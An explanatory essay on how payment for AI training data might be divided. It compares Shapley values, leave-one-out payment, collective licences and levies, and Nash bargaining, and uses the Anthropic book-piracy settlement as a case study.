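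Diehl and Wilson note that leave-one-out payment is less exposed to this problem because it uses only the full model and models with one contributor missing. It is still sensitive to the choice of score. The trade-off is that a rule that pays replaceable contributors has to assign values to models nobody has built, which takes more guesswork the smaller those models are. A's 10, for example, comes entirely from groups without B.

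The values also depend on the test questions. Jia found that deliberately misleading training pictures, which help a classifier resist attacks, became more valuable as the test set included more such pictures. Jia considers this a merit, because a medical record should be worth more for predicting the disease its owner has. But it also lets whoever writes the test influence the payments. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that noise in the test set, or different coverage of borderline cases, can change the values even if the test questions come from the same population. Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, offer a way to calculate in advance how much a dataset's values would shift under a different measure. The parties would then know how much the choice of measure matters, but not which measure to use.

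### Who counts as a party, and who comes first

Payments also depend on who counts as a player in the game. Suppose the computer chips come from a separate company, G, which is as indispensable as the developer. L and G then get about 38 each, C gets 13, and A and B get 5 each. The contributors' total falls from 40 to 23, although the data and the model are unchanged. Counting every indispensable supplier separately, from chipmakers to electricity companies, would leave very little for the people who supplied the data.

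Contributors can exploit the same feature by merging or splitting. If A and B merged, they would get 30 between them instead of 20. If C divided its archive into two halves that were useless without each other, the halves would get about 27 instead of 20. Wang and colleagues recognise that owners might merge, split or copy their data to increase their royalties, and leave the problem to future work. Their appendix adds the developer as an indispensable party, which gets a markedly larger share than any contributor. This result, which they regard as intuitive, follows largely from the assumption that the contributors' data is worth nothing without the developer.

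*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extends credit further, to the base model, the prompt and "builder effort" as well as the training pictures. Builder effort is the human work of tuning and combining models, revising prompts and choosing the best results. The paper divides production into stages, calculates Shapley values within each, and measures value by how closely a group's pictures resemble the finished one. It then corrects the results by giving weak parties less credit for what they add to very small groups and giving less weight to stages further from the finished picture.

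They compared the results with the opinions of 100 volunteers. In one test, the finished picture showed almost no trace of clay animation, although a model for that style was used to make it.

| Party | Ordinary Shapley | With corrections | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face model | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Clay-animation model | 5% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Base model in an ancient style | 23.4% | 25.1% | 27% |
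| Builder effort | 63.1% | 64.3% | 62% |

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues chose the strength of the corrections partly to fit the volunteers' ratings. Shapley's theorem also no longer applies once the corrections are made. They also had to stipulate the value of incomplete groups. In the training stage, for instance, they valued a base model without human effort or training pictures at zero, which favours the builder. Still, the table shows how much a scheme that considers only data may leave out. If builders account for more than 60% of the value at some stage, a rule that excludes them credits their work to other people.

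In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to averaging over every order, because some orders could never occur. For example, a company can't correct a dataset's labels before the dataset exists. Suppose the dataset is worth 60 and the corrections raise this to 80. If the corrections are worthless alone, the ordinary Shapley value gives the dataset 70 and the company 10. Their method, Asymmetric Data Shapley, uses production records to sort the parties into successive stages. It averages only over orders that follow the stages, and uses ordinary Shapley values within each stage. In this example, the dataset gets 60 and the company gets the 20 it added.

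The asymmetric rule also protects original work against later copies. In 100 simulated markets, adding a set of exact copies halved the originals' average payment under the ordinary rule, and adding a second set reduced it to a third of what it had been before any copies. The originals' average payment did not change under the asymmetric rule.

The order of stages can determine almost the entire division, however. In the running example, the data could come first because it exists before L trains on it. The contributors then add nothing, because they have no model, and L gets the whole 100. But L could also come first, because the company and its computers existed before it collected any data. In that case L gets nothing, A and B get 30 each, and C gets 40. Zheng and colleagues require the market's operator to declare the order before seeing the payments, and they extend the method to cases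 where the records support several orders. This approach works better for a label-checking service, whose place in the process is obvious, than for two parties who each need the other to create anything of value.

### Whether uniqueness makes the rule fair

Shapley's theorem shows that anyone who accepts the four axioms and a value function must accept the resulting division, but not that the axioms are the right account of fairness. Zheng and colleagues adapt the axioms to stages of production, so that symmetry applies only within a stage, and prove that only their rule satisfies the new set. The developer in the example gets 60, 100 or nothing, depending on the set of axioms and the order of stages, even though each division comes from the only rule that satisfies its axioms.

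The axioms also exclude considerations that many people would think relevant. Two authors whose books add the same value to every model get equal payments, even if one spent ten years writing and the other a week. This is a problem for anyone who, like Mulligan, wants to infer what people deserve from the Shapley value, though it is no objection to using the Shapley value to summarize contributions.

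Defenders can reply that every rule for dividing money rests on some principle, and that Shapley's axioms make the principles explicit. Someone who prefers another division has to say which axiom they would give up. Few people would pay different amounts for identical contributions, or pay anything for useless data, so the axiom in dispute is additivity. Defenders have a stronger argument here than the one about bookkeeping. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that one can replace both additivity and the null player axiom with the requirement that a party's payment depend only on what that party adds to each group. The Shapley value is still the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency and symmetry. C adds 40 to every group that contains L, whether or not L also sells news. Shrunken leave-one-out payments give C 20 in one case and 29 in the other, which is hard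 to justify to either C or L when C's contribution is the same.

Young's condition makes the axioms more attractive, but it takes the value function and the list of parties as given. Diehl and Wilson think the axioms gain practical legitimacy only when the people affected agree, particularly on how to define and score groups that never existed. A few large owners could agree by contract on the test, the score and the treatment of small groups before anyone knows who will benefit. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with "a handful of owners". A million authors can't negotiate such a contract one by one, so somebody would have to choose the value function for them.

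## Paying through a common pool

In a common pool, one body collects money from developers and divides it by a published rule. This needs no value function, so nobody has to work out what a model would have earned without a particular book. Songwriters have relied on pools for more than a century, because no café owner could ask the composer of every tune for permission.

A common pool can be funded through collective licences or levies. Under a collective licence, one body sells a single permission on behalf of many rightsholders and shares the proceeds among them. A levy is a payment into a fund that is required by law, and whoever pays it does not need permission from each rightsholder.

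### From a songwriter's mandate to a payment

Collecting societies sell collective licences. GEMA, the German society for songwriters and music publishers, represents more than 100,000 music creators. In September 2024, GEMA became the first society in the world to introduce a licence for generative AI, according to its *Two components*.

A collecting society can license only the rights that its members have given it, so it first needs a mandate from them. GEMA has signed supplements to its ordinary contracts for this purpose. LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court's judgment in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, quotes a supplement that gives GEMA the exclusive right to license works for training, fine-tuning and output. GEMA had no such supplement with one of the composers in the case, and two co-writers authorised GEMA by a separate agreement in early 2026.

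The next step is a tariff, which usually has a rate and a base. GEMA asks for 30% of the provider's net income from its generative service. It seems to mean receipts rather than profit, since its example is subscription fees. A generator with €10 million a year in subscriptions would owe €3 million. GEMA also sets a minimum that rises with the amount of music generated, so a service that gives its songs away still has to pay. A second charge, at least as high as the charge for a song by a human, applies when somebody earns money from a generated song on a streaming platform or as background music.

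The society then makes its deductions. GVL, the German society for performers and record producers, subtracts its actual costs and any money it allocates to cultural and social purposes (GVL, 2026). GEMA plans to cut its commission on on-demand music to 7% by 2027 (Music Business Worldwide, *German collection society GEMA to cut on demand music distribution commission*). At that rate, it would keep €210,000 of the €3 million.

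GVL divides the rest using a distribution key. It pays each member according to how much others used the member's recordings, if it can measure this by adequate means. Where it can't, it applies general rules that must consider the extent of use and the performance's cultural or artistic significance. It may also set a minimum below which it pays nothing, so a pool can still leave out the smallest contributors.

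### Voluntary, extended and compulsory pools

GEMA's licence binds only people who have given it their rights. Other arrangements cover more works by taking away some or all of the owner's power to refuse.

| Arrangement | Works covered | Can a rightsholder refuse? | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Members' works | Yes, by staying out | Society and developer |
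| Extended collective licence | Similar works by non-members too | Usually, by opting out | Society and developer |
| Mandatory collective management | All works of a kind | Only through the society | Society and developer |
| Statutory licence | All works that the law names | No | Law or a tribunal |
| Levy | No particular works | Permission plays no part | Law |

The Nordic countries have long used extended licences for large-scale uses such as putting museum collections online. Because these licences bind people who never joined the society, a government usually has to approve them. Denmark's culture ministry approved its first one for text and data mining and for AI tools on 8 December 2025, as Foged (2026) reports in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*.

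Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* distinguishes mandatory management, under which a collecting society can still refuse a developer, from a statutory licence, under which authors cannot refuse and can only claim payment. The article adds that a statutory licence covering almost every existing work may breach the three-step test, the treaty rule that allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that do not unreasonably harm authors.

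Under a statutory licence, developers pay for the use of works, so the owners of those works have a claim to the proceeds. The legislature can spend the proceeds of a levy on anything it chooses, including new films by people whose work no developer has used.

### What a pool can do that separate deals cannot

Negotiating for each work separately can easily cost more than the work would earn, as Meta's budget for books suggested. A collecting society needs only one contract with the developer, and it can add another author for the cost of keeping a record and sending a payment.

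Pools also pay people no developer would negotiate with. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European policy organization, argues that no licensing market could cover most of the material that models learn from, because deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. The 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected fit this description. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, and 26 involved news. Serena Dederding of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency made the same point about creators in evidence to the UK Parliament, describing "a wide group" who cannot yet reach the market.

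If a common pool paid every member of a class, contributors would no longer need to prove that a developer used their work. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, explains that people who sue have to show that their work was in the training data, and can usually do so only if it is recognisable in the output. Most works are not recognisable there.

A developer that has paid into a compulsory pool doesn't have to fear that a court will later find its training unlawful. According to an economic study quoted by PYMNTS, voluntary licensing alone risks high costs for clearing rights and too little training data, because owners opt out, while free use weakens the incentive to create.

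Finally, a pool gives its members the bargaining power of a group. In the running example, a society that represents A, B and C can withhold all 100.

### Licences already on offer

The Swedish music society STIM sells an AI licence that songwriters can choose to join. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and new songs with AI, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*. The fee depends on the number of works, the size of the developer's business and other factors. Rightsholders also receive shares of later revenue, but *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music* gives no figures for them.

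STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. For generated songs, a specialist firm such as Sureel estimates which works influenced each song, and STIM divides the money according to those estimates. Where the estimates are unreliable, STIM will instead divide the money according to how the service used the works in training. STIM calls the estimation technology relatively new and untested, and initially requires monthly reports to evaluate it.

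The five Nordic music societies adopted joint principles in June 2025, as Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025) announced. Like GEMA, they want more than a single payment for training. STIM argues that music creates value when a company trains a model, when it offers the service to users, and when the generated songs earn money elsewhere.

In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) designed a licence for text to cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while answering. The licence is meant to complement direct deals. Publishers opt in, and their works then appear in a repository from which AI companies can license them, according to the law firm Wiggin. The repository also helps developers get clean copies, without which permission to use a book is of little use to them.

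A group of web companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in 2025. The standard lets a site publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read, and ask for payment each time a company copies a page or each time a model uses the page in an answer. It does not set a rate. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, negotiates for sites that join.

Developers can refuse to buy any of these licences. Most of the governments in a summary of EU governments' replies, reported by MLex, said that developers were unwilling to negotiate. Collective licences for AI training were therefore uncommon in the EU.

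Developers have a legal reason to hold back from paying into a common pool. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Whether this exception covers training generative models is in dispute. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the EU's Court of Justice on the question in a case between a Hungarian publisher and Google. Szpunar thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he examined them anyway. He reasoned that training does involve copying works, but that the three-step test doesn't prevent the exception from applying. The court doesn't have to follow his opinion, but if it does, developers would owe nothing for works whose owners hadn't reserved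 that use.

That outcome would embarrass the societies. Still (2026), in *Licensing works for AI*, asks whether Nordic societies comply with EU rules when they sell licences for uses that the law already permits. But that outcome would also weaken the treaty objection to statutory licences. If an exception that pays authors nothing can pass the three-step test, a licence that pays them has a good chance of passing too. The comparison is imperfect, because authors can opt out of the present exception but could not opt out of a statutory licence.

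### Proposals for compulsory payment

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, called in March 2026 for a levy on every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. In return, providers would not be liable for training on material they found online, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the news agency AFP, puts the rate at 1 to 1.5% of revenue and points out that Mistral would benefit from the legal certainty.

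Open Future published a more detailed mechanism on 10 November 2026, after consulting Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The German government then proposed a third version, which the news agency dpa reported on 27 November.

| Proposal | What providers pay on | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1–1.5% of revenue from AI models in Europe | A European fund for new work and the cultural sector |
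| Open Future | A percentage of EU revenue from access to models | Creators and rightsholders, with a fixed share for libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public media |
| German government | Generating content in the EU | Rightsholders who let developers train on their work without a separate fee |

Under Mensch's levy, A, B and C would have no automatic claim to the money, because the fund would invest in new work. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also favours a fund that gives individuals no right to payment, in this case to support open sources of information. Others would go further and pay every citizen a dividend. These schemes may be good policy, but they are not designed to pay people for what they contributed.

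Open Future keeps that aim, but in return asks rightsholders to give up the right to opt publicly available works out of training. They could still keep works behind a paywall, which would leave those works outside the pool and available for private deals. No payment would be due for research or for releasing open models until somebody sold access to a model commercially.

The German plan lets each rightsholder choose between the pool and private negotiation. Payment depends on where a model generates content, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work in it. Stefanie Hubig, the justice minister, argues that EU law governs content generated in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. She noted that the Munich court had applied American law to Suno's training in the United States. Cornelißen points out two difficulties. Payment would be due on content that competes with human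 work, and it is unclear whether that includes computer code, so C in the running example might be left out. The collecting societies, which argued for payment on output before the government did, would also gain a large new income to administer.

EU law has not yet changed. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* describes a draft report in which Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, proposed an interim fee of 5 to 7% of AI companies' global revenue. According to Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, the resolution that the Parliament adopted on 10 March 2026 recommends measures including voluntary collective licensing, agreements by sector and a register of opt-outs. The European Commission's consultation closed on 3 November. A month later, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur : mobilisation de plusieurs pays* (2026) reported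 that thirteen European countries, led by Germany, wanted the rules revised to make AI companies pay creators. The Commission plans to present a package of laws that touches on copyright in the second quarter of 2027, and negotiations with the Parliament and governments would follow.

In December 2025, a working paper from India's government set out a compulsory scheme in which developers would pay an amount linked to their revenue, and collecting bodies would distribute it to registered rightsholders. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the scheme would pay nothing towards the wider stock of shared information, such as Wikipedia. In Australia, a Senate committee recommended in November 2024 that developers license and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and that the government consult on a way to pay creators for commercial AI output. The Australian government ruled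 out a text-mining exception in October 2025.

### Choosing a base and a rate

How much a company pays depends on both the rate and the revenue it applies to. For a company that earns €1 billion worldwide, a quarter of it in Europe, Mistral's levy would cost between €2.5 million and €3.75 million. Voss's fee would cost between €50 million and €70 million, about twenty times as much.

Farchy and Blain (2025), in *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report for the French culture ministry, would base payments into the pool on revenue from deployment. This is the stage when a developer sells access to a model, or another company charges for a product built on it. They choose this stage because training a model only costs money. Companies that build products would therefore pay, as well as the few that train large models.

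Including both types of company can count the same money twice. Suppose L sells access for 60 to a company that sells a finished product for 100. A charge of 5% on each company's revenue yields 8. If the second company can subtract what it paid L from its revenue, the charge yields 5, whether one company does all the work or several share it. Value-added tax avoids double counting in much the same way.

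For the rate, Farchy and Blain start from what a model is for.

| Purpose of the model | Level of payment |
|---|---|
| General use | Basic |
| Culture and media, without competing output | Intermediate |
| Culture and media, with competing output | High |

They considered charging by how the data is used instead, since a dataset usually matters more in fine-tuning than in the first stage of training, where it is mixed with billions of other documents. They rejected this because a developer could buy data at the lower price for first-stage training and then secretly use it for fine-tuning. It is easier to check what a model produces. Instead of measuring how much the data contributed, they presume that a service that makes songs owes a lot to songwriters.

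GEMA can ask for 30% while Mistral offers about 1% partly because a song generator depends on music for nearly everything it sells, whereas a general model also uses books, news, pictures and code. If the collecting societies for all five each charged 30%, the developer would owe 150% of its revenue. A general model needs one total that the sectors then divide, which is a good argument for Open Future's single fund. Songwriters, publishers and photographers would then compete for shares of the same money.

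Farchy and Blain prefer to start with a voluntary marketplace, where rightsholders propose rates and renegotiate them every year. They think a compulsory charge adapts slowly to changes in the market. Their approach still leaves the problem of developers who don't join the marketplace.

### Money that stops at publishers and labels

Collecting money from developers does not guarantee that the people who made the works get paid. Jia and colleagues found disclosed payments of $677.3 million across the 73 deals they examined. Six of those deals mention sharing revenue with creators, but only one has a public figure, which is $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

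The study shows that buyers and sellers rarely provide for creators in a contract when nobody requires them to, but its figures do not measure everything that creators received. Amounts are missing for 57 of the deals, and a newspaper may spend a flat fee on its journalists' salaries without mentioning this in the contract. Most of the deals were also private ones with the owners of large collections, and a society with authors on its board might behave differently.

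The European Parliament has described unlicensed training as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, replies in *A Human Right to AI Remuneration?* (October 2026) that two different rights are involved. Rijo (2026) sets out her argument in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Copyright is property, and creators often transfer it to a publisher, label or studio. The other right, under the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, protects the interests of a work's author. Stronger copyright may therefore enrich companies in the name of human rights, while "leaving creators themselves with little or nothing".

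The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, observed that publishers, producers and collecting societies were sending authors new contracts and competing for the right to license their work for AI training. The legal scholar Drexl (2025) adds that publishers increasingly use AI themselves, which harms the creators whose rights they hold. A publisher that uses AI benefits from cheap models as well as from high licence fees, so its authors can't rely on it to negotiate for them.

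The usual remedy is to give authors a claim they cannot sign away. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger proposes a statutory payment made directly to authors, and Infojustice notes that similar European schemes sometimes split the money equally between authors and producers. Open Future would make the claim impossible to waive, require authors to collect it through a society, and reserve a guaranteed share for authors and performers. It does not specify the size of the shares. If libraries and other stewards of public material received a fifth of a pool of 50, and authors and other rightsholders split the rest equally, the stewards would get 10 and the other two groups would get 20 each.

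A claim of this kind protects authors better than a licence fee does, but a powerful publisher could respond by offering smaller advances. Izyumenko examines a general levy for culture and a legal right for each creator to receive a small payment, and finds weaknesses in both. One difficulty with a levy is that the fund can support festivals and institutions without paying anybody whose work trained a model.

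### Dividing a pool of 50

Suppose L pays 50 into a pool for A, B and C, as an even bargain between L and the contributors might require. L keeps the other 50 whichever key divides the pool, so the choice of key affects only the contributors' shares.

Some keys depend on facts not yet given in the example. Suppose A has 600,000 articles, B has 300,000, and C has 100,000 code files. News accounts for 60% of customers' requests and code for 40%, and A's website has three times as many readers as B's.

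| Key | A (news) | B (news) | C (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each member | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Equal share for each work | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Use: requests, then readership | 22.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| Shapley value, contributors only | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Shapley value, with L as a party | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Equal shares are easy to calculate but also easy to abuse. An equal share for each member rewards newcomers who bring useless data. If each work earns an equal share instead, B can cut each report into three and raise its payment from 15 to 28, while C's falls to 3. A society that pays equal shares, as STIM does for training, therefore needs strict rules about what counts as a work and who may register one.

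A usage key is attractive mainly because it relies on existing records. But readership measures an agency's popularity with people, and L's model learns the same from A as from B, so A gets three times as much as B for an identical contribution. Retrieval is easier, because a service can count how often it consults each document.

The contribution keys correct this by going back to v, which is just as hard to measure as before. They also produce different splits. If L's payment is already fixed, the Shapley calculation can treat L as present from the start. Whichever agency arrives first then adds 60, so each averages 30, while C always adds 40. Scaled down to a pool of 50, this gives 15, 15 and 20. Scaling the earlier values of 10, 10 and 20, which counted L as a party, gives C 5 more and the agencies 5 less between them. The leave-one-out key gives C the whole pool.

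A voluntary pool can also break up, because its members can leave. L, A and C can produce the full 100 without B, so under any key that pays B something, they could drop B and share its money. The leave-one-out key pays B nothing, but it pays C 50 for code that adds only 40, so L would do better to use the news alone. No other key solves the problem while the pool stays at 50. If A and B both get nothing, C has to get the whole 50, and if either agency gets anything, L can replace it with the other. Extended and statutory schemes keep the pool from breaking up by covering everyone, or nearly everyone. Without such a law, a pool of 50 can last only if A and B both refuse to sell to L outside the pool.

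## Splitting the surplus evenly between parties who need each other

The pool of 50 is based on the assumption that L and its contributors are two sides of one bargain and share the 100 equally. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash published the general rule behind this division, which applies when two sides can both gain from a deal and either can refuse it.

### Half the surplus each

The rule starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. Suppose a deal is worth V in total, and the two sides would have d₁ and d₂ without it. The surplus is S = V − d₁ − d₂. If the first side gains g from the deal, the second gains S − g. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of these gains as large as possible, and rearranging the product shows where that happens:

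g × (S − g) = S²/4 − (g − S/2)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, and the second can only lower the result. The product is therefore largest when g = S/2, so each side gets what it would have had anyway plus half the surplus.

L and C, for example, can make 40 together and nothing apart. The product of their gains is 300 if L gets 30 and C gets 10, and 400 if each gets 20. At the uneven split, moving 1 from L to C would raise C's gain by 10% and lower L's by only about 3%. At 20 each, a small transfer lowers one side's gain by the same percentage as it raises the other's.

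Nash derived the rule of maximising the product from four conditions. The sides leave no money unclaimed, and two sides in identical positions gain equally. Changing the units of one side's payoffs does not change the outcome, and neither does removing options the sides would not have chosen. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached the same division from a model of haggling. If two sides take turns making offers and delay hurts both equally, their agreement gets closer to an even split as the time between offers shrinks.

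Nash's solution splits the surplus evenly only if both sides value money in the same way. Its payoffs measure how much each side values an outcome, and a freelance writer with rent to pay may value the first $1,000 far more than the tenth. If the writer's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, the product √g × (S − g) is largest at g = S/3, so the writer gets a third and the company two thirds. As a forecast of real negotiations, Nash's theory therefore often predicts that the needier side will get less. Symmetric bargaining gives both sides half regardless of such differences, because it is a rule about what they should get.

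An even split requires much less information than the Shapley value. The parties have to know the total and what each side would have without a deal, but not what a model trained on each possible selection of sources would earn. But the developer usually knows the total best. If L convinces the contributors that the model is worth 60, they will settle for 30 instead of 50.

### Equal necessity as an equal claim

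L can argue that C's archive would earn nothing from AI without a developer, and C can reply that L would earn nothing from code without the archive. Both can make the same argument, so neither has a better claim to a larger share of the 40. Like the blades of Mill's scissors, each needs the other, which is a reason to split the 40 evenly.

Suppose the model were worth 100 with L, A, B and C together, and nothing if any one of them were missing.

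| Rule | Each party gets | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 400 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining | 25 | 100 |

Removing any one of the four parties reduces the value from 100 to zero, so each party's leave-one-out value is 100. The Shapley value averages over every order in which the parties could join, and the last to join is credited with the full 100. Each party is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 25. Nash's rule maximises the product of the four parties' gains, which add up to 100. That product is largest when the gains are equal, so each party again gets 25.

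The Shapley value and Nash bargaining also agree whenever there are only two sides and the payoffs are in money. Suppose the sides can earn d₁ and d₂ alone and V together. The Shapley value gives side 1 the average of what it adds when it arrives first, d₁, and when it arrives second, V − d₂. This average is d₁ plus half the surplus, which is also side 1's share under Nash bargaining.

The two rules give different results in the original example, where A and B can replace each other. A four-way Nash bargain still gives each party 25, because it considers only full agreement and total breakdown. It ignores the possibility that L could drop A and still make 100 with B and C. Paying A for a veto it doesn't have is hard to defend, so the argument from necessity supports equal shares only among parties who can block the deal.

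If L instead bargains with each contributor separately, it has 60 without C's code. The surplus from a deal with C is 40, and C gets half of that, 20. L loses nothing by refusing one news agency as long as the other will sell, so A and B get nothing and L keeps 80. By contrast, the Shapley value gives A and B 10 each and L 60.

### When uniting pays and when it costs

A and B can acquire a veto by negotiating together. The next table gives Shapley values, treating contributors who unite as a single party.

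| Contributors who unite | L | All contributors together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 |
| A, B and C | 50 | 50 |

A single body that bargains with L for all the contributors gets 50, which is 10 more than they get in total when they bargain separately. The whole gain comes from A and B no longer competing. The archive adds no bargaining power, but it would get 20 on its own and has no reason to join for less, so the body's distribution key has to give it at least 20.

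In the Shapley calculation, the extra 10 comes from the game worth −60 that corrects for the agencies' overlap. Its members split that loss evenly. A and B together bear 40 when they are two of three members, but only 30 once they merge and the game has two members. If L bargained separately with everyone, uniting would be worth more, because the contributors' total would rise from 20 to 50.

Merging has the opposite effect on complements. When all four parties are necessary, A and B get 25 each. If they merge, only three parties remain, and the pair's total falls from 50 to 33.3. If all three contributors merged, their total would fall from 75 to 50. They lose because an equal split gives the same share to each party with a veto, and parties who merge have only one veto between them. The game theorist John Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox.

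An equal split gives owners of complementary material a reason to stay separate, or even to split themselves up, because each party gets its own share. If 99 contributors each held data essential to the model, the developer would get 1% and might well abandon the project, leaving everyone with nothing. The rules for an equal split therefore have to define in advance who counts as one party. They could, for instance, treat the owners of a song's words, tune and recording as a single party.

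Unions are therefore most useful to people whose work is interchangeable, such as news agencies reporting the same events or illustrators with similar styles. The owner of a unique archive needs a union less because it can already block its part of the deal alone.

### What each side has without a deal

The size of the surplus that the sides split evenly depends on the disagreement point. Suppose A, B and C negotiate as one body and the model is still worth 100.

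| What happens without a deal | L has | Contributors have | Surplus | Payment under an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L cannot use the data and has no substitute | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| L builds a model worth 70 from free material | 70 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| L uses the data without paying | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another developer pays the contributors 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 65 |
| L uses the data and the contributors sue | 72 | 20 | 8 | 24 |

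The last row assumes that the contributors have a 30% chance of winning damages of 80 and that a trial would cost each side 4. Their expected award is 24. Settling saves the two sides only the 8 in legal costs, so half the surplus is small and the expected award makes up nearly the whole payment. If the law doubled the damages, the payment would double to 48, even with the same data and model.

The law therefore largely determines the price, and courts have so far ruled differently. In the United States, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case that three authors brought against the developer of the Claude models. He held that training on books was fair use if the company had acquired them legally, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. He did not excuse the company's use of shadow libraries. According to the US District Court for the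 Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen in 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022.

Alsup's reasoning would leave most authors with little to bargain over. If a developer can buy a book for $20, scan it and train on the scan, it has no reason to pay much more than $20 for a licence, however useful the book is. Chhabria ruled for Meta in the same month, but under his reasoning authors might still win if they can prove that AI-written books take their sales. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. Ross appealed. A developer that competes directly with its sources is therefore in a weaker legal position than one that doesn't.

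In a case brought by GEMA, the Munich regional court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics they had memorised, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled the same month that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on, because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If the EU's exception covers training, as Szpunar advised, only owners who have reserved their rights will have anything to bargain with.

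The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. OpenAI disputed the court's jurisdiction because it trains its models abroad. The location of training matters in all these countries. If a court applies only the law of the place where a company trained its model, the company can set its own disagreement point by choosing where to train. The compulsory licence in the Indian government's working paper would remove the disagreement point, since owners could not refuse and the price would not come from bargaining.

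RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from an organization that campaigns for new forms of shared ownership, goes further and argues that no clean ruling on fair use is possible. It claims that a finding of fair use would excuse every later technology that strains the law, while a finding of infringement would bring trillions of dollars in damages against companies that the U.S. government considers essential to national security. This seems too strong, because Alsup reached a middle position by ruling separately on the training and on how the company got its books. But the argument does explain why both sides have reason to fear a final judgment, and that fear leads to settlements.

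### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled in August 2025, with a trial over the piracy set for December. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before deductions. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out where the money goes.

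| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund, before interest | $1,500.0 million |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million |
| Reserve for running the settlement | $18.2 million |
| Left for rightsholders | about $1,377.6 million |
| Works claimed, out of 482,460 | 440,490 |
| Average for each claimed work | about $3,130 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower sum would be a windfall given the hours they had worked, and awarded nearly 6.8% of the fund. Two law firms she left out of the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

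The Authors Guild expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, at $2,203.56 a work, or about 70% of the total. The rest is to follow once Anthropic pays the remainder into the fund, which it must do within 30 days of its stock market listing in mid-November. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless their contract sets a different split. Self-published authors receive the full amount.

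The size of the settlement depended on Anthropic's legal exposure, and nobody had to estimate what the books were worth to a model. U.S. law allows courts to award statutory damages, which don't require proof of a particular loss. The notice to the class gave a range of $200 to $150,000 a work, and the ordinary minimum is $750. For 482,460 works, damages would total about $362 million at $750 each and about $72 billion at $150,000 each. The settlement is four times the lower total and 2% of the higher one. Martínez-Olguín judged it against the risk that the authors would lose at trial or on appeal and get nothing.

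Anthropic states that none of the pirated files from the two libraries were in the training data of any model it has released commercially. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the payments as being for pirated copies used to train Claude, but Alsup had certified the class only for the piracy, not for training. If Anthropic's statement is correct, rightsholders were due $1.5 billion even though these copies contributed nothing to its commercial models and so had leave-one-out and Shapley values of zero.

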